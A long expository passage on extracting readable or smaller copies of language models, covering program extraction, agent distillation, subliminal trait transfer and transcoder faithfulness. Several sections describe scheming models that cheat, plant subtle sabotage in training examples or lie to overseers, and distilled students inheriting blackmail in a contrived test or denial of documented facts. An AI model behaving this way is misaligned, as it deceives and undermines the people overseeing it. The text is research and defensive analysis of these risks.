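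After training on 96 hidden programs, the model was tested on 11 new ones. Its average pass rate was 0.61, compared with 0.28 before training. It had learned to test more boundary cases, such as zero, negative numbers and empty lists. It did best on a program that turns months into seasons (0.94) and poorly on one that turns marks into grades (0.45). There, it often found the right structure but put the cut-offs in the wrong place, for example starting an A at 90 instead of 93. Such an error could matter a lot in bargaining. A program that puts the seller's limit at €8,400 instead of €8,500 would handle most offers correctly but not a buyer's carefully chosen €8,450.

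The pass rates also somewhat overstate performance, because they count the best of the five turns, and a user would not know which turn was best. More importantly, the hidden functions were ordinary short programs. Each had an exact answer and always gave the same output for the same input, neither of which is true of a language model.

Tey and Jiang extracted rules from a real language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in a simpler setting where the program-writer received a fixed set of examples and couldn't choose its own. They asked Gemini whether to buy various houses, given the price, the floor area and the distance to a school. The extracted program answers yes if the price is below 150,000, the area is above 1,000 square feet and the distance is more than 0.2. It matched 87% of Gemini's answers on new houses, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often Gemini answered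 no. If Gemini answered no for 85% of the houses, a program that always answered no would match it 85% of the time. In a second task, Gemini had to pick its favourite of two numbers, and the program "choose the second" matched its choice 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Often nobody can choose the inputs, and an observer has only a record of what the agent did. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, developed a method for this case, called ROTE. A language model reads a short record of an agent's behaviour and writes 30 small Python programs that might have produced it. ROTE then weights the programs by how well they fit:

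P(program | record) ∝ P(program) × ∏ P(action | situation, program)

The product runs over the steps in the record. P(program) is the probability the language model gave to the program's text when writing it. At each step, the action the program predicts gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally. With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, for example, a correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and a wrong one by 0.02. One mistake therefore leaves a program with 1/45 of the weight it would have had after a correct prediction, but doesn't rule it out. The forecast for the next action is a weighted vote among the programs.

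Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on a grid where agents move coloured blocks and in Partnr, a household simulator where language-model agents do chores. They compared it with behaviour cloning, asking a language model for the next action, and AutoToM, which first infers the agent's beliefs and goals. ROTE beat all three in every setting. The table gives the best result for each method that uses a language model.

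| Observed agents | ROTE | Asking a language model | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents on the grid, several steps ahead | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% |
| People on the grid, several steps ahead | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Language-model agents in the household, next step | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The last row is the closest to extracting an agent from a language model. ROTE was far more accurate than the alternatives there, but it still got the agent's next step wrong almost half the time. The task was also easier than predicting the agent's full action, since ROTE had to predict only which of 19 tools the agent would use next, such as "pick up" or "explore", and not which object it would use the tool on. Requiring the programs to follow a strict plan of states and transitions lowered the accuracy from 53.7% to 44.0%.

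Such a program can also mislead readers. One household program printed by Jha and colleagues has separate instructions for exploring, picking things up and putting them down, but it always uses the explore tool when that tool is available. The tidying instructions, which take up most of the code, apply only when the agent can't explore.

On the grid, ROTE's most probable program worked about as well alone as all 30 programs combined, so a reader might need just one. ROTE also predicted people's next moves about as well as other people did, although people predicted better when the task had a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

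LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for programs that would produce individual mistakes. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The method starts with a program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model is given someone's wrong answer and suggests small sets of edits to the program. A computer then runs each edited version and keeps only those that reproduce the wrong answer exactly.

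In one puzzle, the shape that differs from the others should turn red. A common human mistake was to colour the rightmost shape instead, and the method found a program that makes the same mistake. The program also gets the first two of the three examples right, which suggests how people might have arrived at the mistaken rule.

The method reproduced 49.1% of the human errors. For two open-weight models, it reproduced between 51.5% (Qwen3.5-27B) and 62.8% (GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning effort). Much of this success comes from the language model that suggests the edits. On the puzzles where both were tested, the method explained 52.5% of human errors, while a brute-force search of more than 16 million single-line changes explained 25.8%. The programs the method wrote for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were shorter than those it wrote for correct answers, by 29.3% at low effort and 18.6% at high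 effort, so the model seems to use simpler rules when it reasons less.

However, these percentages measure something weaker than an extracted agent's fidelity. The language model saw each wrong answer before it wrote the program, so a match shows only that the program fits a known answer, not that it can predict a new one. Each program also explains only one answer to one puzzle. For a typical human error, the method found two different programs, and the answer alone can't show which of them, if either, the person had in mind. A stricter test would give the same solver a new grid on which the two programs produce different answers.

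The method also needs a correct program to start from, but bargaining has no correct answer. The manufacturer's written pricing policy might work as the starting point instead. The edits to it would then show where the sales model departs from its instructions, which both the manufacturer and a buyer would like to know.

### Small without being readable

The simulated stock market shows that an extracted agent can run without a language model and still be unreadable. One run of 102 trading days took 203,100 calls to the DeepSeek model, so Niu and colleagues built a cheaper substitute for the traders.

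1. They recorded one full run, including everything the model wrote on the way to each trade: its queries, a summary of market indicators, the day's analysis and the reason for the order.
2. An encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, converted each piece of text into a list of 1,024 numbers.
3. They trained a network with 13.2 million parameters to predict the list for each stage, and then the trade.
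4. During training, they replaced some of the recorded lists with the student's own predictions, so that it learned to work from its own output. DAgger has a similar purpose, but here the source did not label any new situations.

The student writes no text and takes 0.14 milliseconds per decision when it processes decisions in large batches. Niu and colleagues score it by averaging its accuracy on the source's purchases and its accuracy on the source's sales, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. The student scored 83.5% when given the source's analyses and 77.8% when it relied on its own, as it would in use.

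The aim was to preserve the meaning of what the traders write, and the evidence for that is mixed. The student clearly uses the analysis it is given, since an analysis from a trader who had made the opposite choice changed 64.7% of its decisions, compared with 12.8% when the other trader had made the same choice. But the researchers also trained versions in which each trader's record of past analyses and reasons came from a different trader, and these scored 78.2% when run on their own output, no worse than the original. A set of decision trees that used only the numerical data scored 80.6% on the easier test, less than three points behind the student.

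The student's traders also exchanged far fewer lots than the source's, 2,322 per index per day compared with 13,484. The accuracy scores don't reflect this difference because they measure only whether a trader buys or sells, not how much.

The student is in one respect less useful than the DeepSeek model for understanding the traders, because it replaces the model's written analyses with lists of numbers.

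Most work on distilling agents has other goals than readability. Luo, Wang and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, a review of work available up to August 2026, define agent distillation as the lasting transfer of a teacher's knowledge to a student in order to make the student more competent. They write the ideal as choosing the knowledge K that maximizes

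competence of the student given K − complexity of K

The formula rewards compact knowledge, but it has no term for whether a person can understand the student or whether the student behaves like the teacher. Luo and colleagues sort methods by whether the knowledge ends up in a model's weights, in reusable items such as notes and scripts, or in the software that runs the agent. They don't sort methods by readability. Methods that put the knowledge in the weights, such as FireAct, AgentTuning and MiniLLM, produce another language model, often a smaller one.

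People can often read the notes, scripts and workflows, but a language model usually still has to carry them out. In the survey's main example, a coding agent repairs a program and passes on what it learned: reproduce the failure first, keep changes local, run the relevant test before the full set, and undo any change that breaks something else. The four rules for selling a milling machine are just as short, and a buyer can use them to work out the seller's next price. The coding advice doesn't let anyone predict which lines of code the student will change, because that depends on what its language model counts as a local change.

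## Small neural copies and what they inherit

People usually make a smaller version of a language model by training another neural network on its outputs. Such a copy accepts free text, as the source does, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts a rule may use. But the copy may be as hard to explain as ARC's 432-weight network. The researchers who studied that network also built one by hand for the same task. Its 22 hidden units all have known functions, and it is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained network. Yet they could not match most of the trained network's hidden units to units in their own, so understanding their own network did not enable them to explain the trained one.

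Some researchers still expect certain copies to be safer than their sources, even if no one reads the weights. A copy could start from a model that people already trust, or lack skills that make the source dangerous.

### Starting from a trusted model

Ryan Greenblatt set out the first of these hopes in 2025, in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*. Suppose a developer has a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals the developer did not intend. The developer trains a weaker model, which is almost certainly not misaligned in this way, to imitate records of the powerful model at work. This student starts out less capable but need not be smaller. By default, Greenblatt imagines it having about as many weights as the powerful model and ending up about as capable. In the central case, the developer has used reinforcement learning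 to turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a powerful agent. The developer then distils the agent's skills back into the same base model, which costs far less than the reinforcement learning did.

The student might inherit the original model's abilities without its bad aims because the developer can choose the student's training data. When training the original model, the developer had to use whatever tasks taught it most, including tasks that rewarded cheating. Suppose this cheating led the model to scheme, that is, to work against its developer while appearing cooperative. Once the model is capable, it can produce examples on any task. The developer can train it not to cheat on a chosen set of tasks, throw out the examples in which it still cheats, and train the student on the rest. The student then never goes through the training that led the original model to scheme.

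Greenblatt also suggests, more speculatively, that the student might learn to predict a range of agents that would all have produced the same training data, instead of becoming one particular schemer. Some of these agents would have poor strategies, which people could detect. But an accurate enough student might predict exactly the schemer it was copied from, including the rare occasions when that schemer would act.

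Greenblatt calls these techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and gives several ways they could fail. The filter may miss subtle sabotage that a scheming source plants in the examples. One remedy is to question the student during training, since there may be a period when it can recognize a bad example but has not yet learned to lie about it. Harmless examples may also contain so much information about the source that the student develops a similar internal structure. And if training tends to turn any sufficiently capable model into a schemer, better data won't help, and Greenblatt describes this case as possibly hopeless.

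### Skills that stay behind

Researchers have better experimental evidence on removing skills than on removing aims. Developers can train a model to stop showing an unwanted skill, which researchers call *unlearning*, but a little further training on the right examples usually brings the skill back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a distilled copy recovers the skill as easily.

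Researchers trained a language model with 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, treating Korean as the unwanted skill, and trained a second network of the same design on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only network's outputs on both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other started from random weights. Both matched the English-only network almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained them on Korean again, the formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only network. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. So even if two networks match perfectly on the available tests, they may respond differently to more training.

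Developers would not normally have an English-only network to copy, so Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods to the bilingual model and distilled each result into a network with random weights. These copies resisted relearning much better than the models they came from, but their resistance depended on the quality of the teacher. In arithmetic, one method left a teacher that was worse at the wanted skills and better at the unwanted ones than the other methods did, and its copy was less resistant.

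Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

A larger α erases more of the old network and takes more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% as much computation, and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The method again slowed relearning, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they distilled on too little data.

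In all these experiments, the student began copying the teacher only after the teacher had stopped showing the skill. The results are encouraging for abilities that a source can be trained not to use, but they provide much less evidence about an aim that affects how the source answers ordinary questions.

A copy can also be safer because it does only one job. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that narrow models may have fewer dangerous abilities and be easier to verify. But their experiments suggest that such models can be hard to train from scratch. In a toy task, a network had to report whether the number of ones among certain bits was odd or even. Four easy versions used four bits each, and a hard version used all sixteen. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks trained on the easy and hard versions together learned the hard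 one, compared with none of the 40 trained on the hard version alone. The researchers call the task contrived, and some real systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training. But where skills build on one another in this way, getting a narrow model may require training a broad one first.

*Pruning* then shrinks the broad network by deleting the units that matter least for the wanted skill. In the toy networks, skills often shared units. Even when a network was pruned as far as possible without losing the wanted skill, a little retraining often recovered part of an unwanted one. Extra training before pruning, to concentrate the wanted skill in fewer units, could prevent this. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found that pruning-based methods produced better small, narrow models than distillation did, both for recognizing handwritten digits and for language models. This makes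 the choice between the two methods awkward for a developer, because a pruned copy keeps some of the source's weights, along with whatever else those weights do.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that distillation can also transmit a trait through data that have nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, describe the set-up:

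1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a list of numbers. A filter removes any response that contains something other than numbers.
3. A student without the instruction trains on the requests and responses.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student may now name cats much more often. Misaligned behaviour can pass to a student in the same way. The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student start from the same model. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why: in that case, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

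The core of the argument is short. Let both models start with weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training shift its weights by a small amount Δ. On some input, the two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output changes with each weight. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's move and the teacher's is

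Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. If the shift Δ gave the teacher its trait, the student usually acquires a little of it too.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and w₂ alone determines its preference for cats. The base model has weights (0, 0), and the teacher, which started from them, has (0, 1). On the unrelated input (3, 1), the teacher outputs 1, and a training step of size 0.1 moves a student from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.1). On the input (3, −1), the teacher outputs −1, and the step moves the same student from (0, 0) to (−0.3, 0.1) instead. Either way, the student's preference for cats rises by 0.1. But a student that starts at (2, 0) outputs 6 on the first input, compared with the teacher's 1, and the step moves it to (0.5, −0.5). Its preference for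 cats falls because it did not share the teacher's starting weights.

Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this case in a network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student, with the same starting weights, learned only to match the three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It could then read 55.28% of real digits on average, where guessing would give about 10%. On about 78% of steps, its updates pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit reading. When the researchers removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10.14%, although the student matched the meaningless outputs just as well. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but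 blocking a trait this way requires knowing the trait in advance.

### How dependable the effect is

In language models, the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect depended heavily on the size of the addition, called its rank. A liking for cats passed on best at rank 8 and a liking for eagles at rank 64. Much larger or smaller ranks weakened the effect, and training all the weights made it disappear.

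The effect also depended on the standing instructions that came with the question. Before training, a Qwen model from Alibaba named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no instructions. Much of the effect depended on the word "Qwen" in the instructions.

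Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit behaviour. But LoRA cannot be the only cause of the effect, since Kitkana and Arora trained all the weights in their digit networks. Hu and colleagues also produced the effect in language models that had shown no sign of it, by adding tokens to the student's instructions or by training only the part of the network that represents words. A student may therefore show no inherited trait when tested because of how it was trained, even though the data still carry the trait.

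The trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to express traits similar to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's exact favourite can miss what the student picked up. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a simple account in which the student learns a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity.

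### Finding a trait that nobody has named

A developer who suspects a hidden trait usually doesn't know what to test for. Hu and colleagues try to recover the instruction that gave the teacher its trait from the training data. In theory, no other instruction makes the teacher's answers as probable. Their method, SALVE, first finds a list of numbers that affects the model as the instruction would. It then has the model describe that list in words and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. When the data were number sequences from teachers that preferred cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered instructions named the right animal. Standard prompt search methods, which don't have the model describe anything, never named it. SALVE sometimes named the trait even when training on the data had not passed it to a student.

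Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights. They have one teacher produce data for several different tasks, train a separate copy of the base model on each, and compare the changes in the weights. Useful skills should vary from task to task, while a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear in every copy to about the same degree. The method, STIFLE, estimates the trait's direction as

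S⁻¹ × average change

where S measures how much the changes vary across tasks. Suppose three copies move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 9, 3 and 3 along a skill's. The average changes are 1 and 5, so the skill dominates. The variances are about 0.0067 and 8, and dividing by them gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill. Developers can then exaggerate the change in that direction to see what the trait is, or remove it. On Qwen models with animal preferences, the method found the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss on the tasks.

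STIFLE always returns some direction, whether or not there is a trait, so Egan and colleagues describe it as a screening procedure. It also assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks, which may be false in bargaining, where a seller's habit of bluffing could help it sell.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from a single student's weight changes, without the training data. It compares those changes with directions that represent words in the base model. It also notes that the earlier studies don't establish whether a student that talks about owls has inherited its teacher's love of owls or only the topic.

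### Traits that survive filtering

A trait can get past a filter even when the teacher and student have different starting weights. In 2026 the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts, using answers from different teachers. When trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student expressed doubt that the year was 2026 and used blackmail in a contrived test. It mostly did neither when trained on answers from several other companies' models. Deleting the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned dates had almost no effect on the doubts, but replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with another model's removed them. The team found the same pattern for blackmail when it deleted role-play prompts or replaced the answers to them. The team counts this as evidence against subliminal learning, because the teacher and the student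 had different starting weights. It suggests that when examples of a behaviour are missing, the student generalizes from the teacher's other answers.

*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) found the same pattern across model families. The teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, denied about 44% of documented facts on topics politically sensitive in China. The student, a Llama model from Meta that had not been trained for chat, denied about 1%. After training on Qwen's answers to 20,000 general prompts, minus four that a classifier had flagged as sensitive, the student denied about 35%. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from another model lowered the rate to about 5%. Blackmail spread less easily, passing from a Gemma model to one student, whose rate rose from 5% to 26%, but not to another. Why the denials spread is unsettled, though early follow-up work suggests that answers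 on general politics may explain it.

So deleting every conversation in which the milling machine seller lied about a machine's history might not make the distilled copy honest. Training the copy on honest answers to the same questions would probably work better.

### A theorem about untrusted copies

*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI* examines whether people could safely use a copy built by an untrusted AI. Let g be the function to copy, such as a trusted person's judgement, and let f be the AI's copy. Both take n bits and return one bit. For a limited time, a human can ask for g's answer on any input. After that, the human has only f, and must decide for each input whether to use f's answer or flag it as doubtful. If f is an exact copy and the AI has been honest, the human may flag at most 1% of inputs. If f is wrong on one input, chosen at random and unknown to the human,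 the human must flag that input.

By the theorem, the human can win with probability above 98% if n is large enough and g belongs to a known class of functions, each of which can be described in n² bits and computed quickly. The human's strategy has three steps.

1. Ask for g's answers on n³ random inputs. Call the set of functions in the class that match all of them B.
2. Ask the AI how many functions B contains, and demand an interactive proof, an exchange in which a false claim is almost certain to fail.
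3. For each new input, ask the AI to prove that more than 99% of the functions in B agree with f. If it can't, flag the input.

A function that is wrong on at least 1/n of inputs passes every test in step 1 with probability at most (1 − 1/n)^(n³), or about e^(−n²). The class has at most 2^(n²) functions, so there is almost no chance that any bad one passes. With n = 10, for example, each bad function passes with probability at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and there are about 10³⁰ functions, so the chance that any bad one passes is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. On a typical input, nearly every function in B is therefore right, and if f is wrong there, almost all of B gives a different output.

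The human never has to understand f, which makes the result attractive for neural copies. But its author lists serious obstacles. The AI has to count the functions in B, which is an extremely hard computation, and keep supplying proofs for as long as people use f. The theorem also covers only an error in a random place. An AI that wanted to cause harm would choose the place, just as a dishonest seller would build in a concession for buyers who mention bankruptcy rather than for a random message. Finally, the proof's bounds keep the flags below 1% only when n is at least 10,000, which requires asking for g's answer a trillion times.

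### Hidden traits in a readable program

Subliminal learning can't affect the four rules for selling the milling machine, because they share no weights with the sales model and nobody trained them by small steps towards its outputs. It could still affect a language model that works alongside them. For example, the manufacturer might use a second model to pick out the facts in each message. If that model started from the same weights as the sales model and was trained on its outputs, it might inherit a trait that makes it overlook certain facts, and reading the rules would not reveal the problem.

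Habits that show in the source's ordinary answers can easily pass into a program. If the sales model holds out for higher prices from buyers who write poor English, a decision tree that receives writing quality as an input may include a test for it, which a reader could find and delete. If the tree receives only the buyer's country, it may use that instead, much as the Pong program used the opponent's height in place of the ball's, and the bias would be harder to recognize.

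A scheming source could also give misleading answers while people extract rules from it. Any resulting weakness is visible in a short program, but readers still have to notice what the rules allow. Rule 3, for example, rewards tiny raises, a flaw that is easy to overlook.

A behaviour that never appears in the extraction data will usually be missing from the program. If no buyer in the records mentioned bankruptcy, the four rules won't include the sales model's concession to buyers who do. This helps a manufacturer that replaces the model with the rules, but it can mislead an inspector who reads the rules to learn about the model, because the model still has the weakness.

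## Building a readable model from a network's internals

Two programs can match all of a source's recorded answers and still differ on new inputs, as with the two versions of rule 3 for the milling machine seller. A few more queries can show which one is right, if someone has thought of both. To guard against differences nobody has thought of, some researchers build the readable model from the source's internal computation instead of its answers. They hope a copy that works the same way will also behave the same way on untested inputs.

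This is called *mechanistic faithfulness*, and it requires more than fidelity. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with identical results. Two sorting programs that also hold the same contents in memory after every step probably use the same algorithm. Building a copy from the source's intermediate steps applies a similar constraint.

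### Replacing parts of a language model

A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In each layer, *attention* updates these lists with information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, updates each token's list separately. An MLP's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

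*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explored *transcoders*, which are wide substitutes for MLPs, as a tool for this problem. Researchers train a transcoder to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input while keeping most of its own units at zero. These units, called *features*, often respond to one recognizable thing, such as the word "digital".

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a version at Anthropic called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. At layer ℓ, it computes

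a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

Here x is the residual stream, a is the activity of the features, and ŷ is the estimate of the MLP's output. E and D are weight matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between ŷ and the true output while penalizing active features. The largest transcoder for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on a typical token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million, with about 235 active.

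Replacing every MLP with the transcoder, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a *replacement model* that can run on any text. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement had the same most likely next token as the source in 50% of tests. The tests covered only tokens that the source predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is presumably higher on ordinary text, which has many easy tokens. But if a reply contained ten tokens as hard as these, and the matches were independent, the replacement would reproduce all ten about once in a thousand tries. Part of the problem, as in behaviour cloning, is that the transcoder was trained on the source's internal states but in use receives states altered by its own earlier errors.

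Other replacement models have done better on other tests. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights, but the prompts were chosen for that study, so the figure isn't comparable with the 50%. In *DifFRACT* (2026), the replacement for part of an image generator kept the composition and style of the pictures but lost fine details such as textures and small objects. A replacement seller that kept the gist of the source's replies but lost the details might well get the price wrong.

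### One prompt at a time

Because of these errors, Ameisen and colleagues mostly studied a *local* replacement model, built for a single prompt. It uses the source's attention patterns from that prompt and adds a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong. If an MLP outputs 5.0 and the transcoder estimates 4.2, the local model adds 0.8. These corrections make the local model's output match the source's exactly, but they are unexplained, and a different prompt would need different ones.

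The researchers then draw a graph of which features influenced which others on the way to the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of paths estimates the sum and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. To check the graph, they reversed the activity of the features for the final 6 inside Haiku itself. Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which is consistent with the graph. It is harder to explain why that digit became 8. The sum 9 + 9 ends in 8, but reversing the features for the 9 instead produced 91, and 6 + 6 ends in 2.

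More systematic checks gave mixed results. One feature's influence on another in the graph correlated fairly well (0.72) with the effect of switching the first one off in the source. When the researchers made the same change in the source and the local model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

The graphs also leave out how the source computes where to attend, which can be the most important part. In answer to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku chose B, 1945. The graph shows that it said "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model picked out 1945. Unusual inputs cause a different problem. When a user asked for malware in scrambled capitals and Haiku refused, the part of the graph covering the scrambled words was almost entirely unexplained correction. A buyer trying to exploit the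 sales model might well write unusual messages too.

Other groups have since re-implemented the method and, according to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring language models' features, reproduced many of the original findings. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released software that trained a cross-layer transcoder for a Llama model with a billion weights in 17 hours on eight processors. The transcoder scores about 0.8 on a measure of how much of the influence in a graph runs through features instead of corrections. This score does not mean that it agrees with the source model 80% of the time.

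That transcoder has more than a million features, so a replacement model isn't small in the way an extracted agent needs to be. Only the graph for a single prompt becomes small, and only after heavy pruning. For one acronym that the 18-layer model completed, pruning at the standard setting left 55 nodes.

### When a transcoder takes a shortcut

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output by a different route. Olah built a simple case, a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. An exact solution needs two units per number:

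|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on varied inputs found this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder now devoted a feature to that one input. This satisfied the penalty on active features, because one feature could do the work of three, but the source has no special treatment of that input at all.

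Changing an input slightly reveals the shortcut. Changing the second number never affects the first output in the source, but it can in the transcoder, because the memorized feature responds to all three numbers together. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences in how the two networks' outputs respond to small changes in their inputs, and the memorized feature disappeared. Olah calls this result preliminary and suggests that perfect agreement may not be desirable in a language model, where each neuron helps represent several things.

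*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes a more specific objection to Anthropic's method. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to decide whether, of four inputs a, b, c and d that are each +1 or −1, a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

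If a differs from b, then one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0, and g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The source therefore needs two steps and cannot compute the answer without the second-layer neuron.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly using eight working features, all in the first layer. These features amounted to a lookup table: four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the network looks up its answer in one step.

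The training penalty encourages the use of an early feature to do the later layers' work, because the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a length of √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2, while four separate features, one for each layer, would have a total length of 4.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder used over three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary per-layer transcoders used about the same number in every layer. The two kinds also led to different explanations of how a small Gemma model completes the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer explanation was that the model had memorized the text. The other explanation included a general mechanism for lists of present-tense verbs, which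 also worked on a licence that the researchers made up. But nobody knows how Gemma does it, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer explanation could be right.

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic had already conceded part of this. They describe a case in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark seem to reinforce each other over several layers, an interaction that the cross-layer transcoder hides. Critics of the ICML argument asked whether the shortcut matters if the outputs are always right. Georg Lange, one of the researchers behind the argument, replied that a transcoder is supposed to show how the source network solved the task, and that two programs can multiply any pair of numbers correctly by different methods. But for someone who only wants to predict a seller, a different method matters only if it leads to different behaviour somewhere, and the experiment with four inputs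 covered all 16 possible cases. The worry applies to language models because nobody can test them on every input.

The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalize a feature separately for each layer it writes to. Jakob Hansen tried a version of this on Qwen 3 models and reports that it made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (October 2026) question whether transcoders are the right building blocks. They examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of the features copy single neurons of the source. These copies are a minority of the features, but in late layers they typically account for about half of all feature activity. When the researchers retrained a transcoder with about a million features from a different random start, about 91% of the neuron copies reappeared,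 compared with about 1% of the other features. The neuron copies also matched the source's response to small input changes much better than the other features did.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the 50 or so most active neurons on each token and trained a simple correction to the output. The resulting replacement model matched the source's predictions more closely than the transcoders did. Transcoders still have an advantage for narrow concepts. For 75.6% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers found a transcoder feature that responded most strongly to that phrase, but they found almost no such neurons. A rule about a specific phrase, such as "cash today", might therefore need features that won't reappear if someone retrains the transcoder.

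### Decompiling a transformer

Unlike a graph for one prompt, a program shows what the network would do with other prompts. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) convert whole networks into programs in RASP, a family of programming languages whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. One kind of instruction selects earlier positions in the text and averages what they contain, as attention does. Another transforms the result at each position, as an MLP does.

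The first of the method's two stages rewrites the network as a program with a separate variable for every path that information can take through the layers. The researchers proved that this program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if a fixed linear formula can replace the component that rescales numbers between layers. The program is readable in principle but enormous, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

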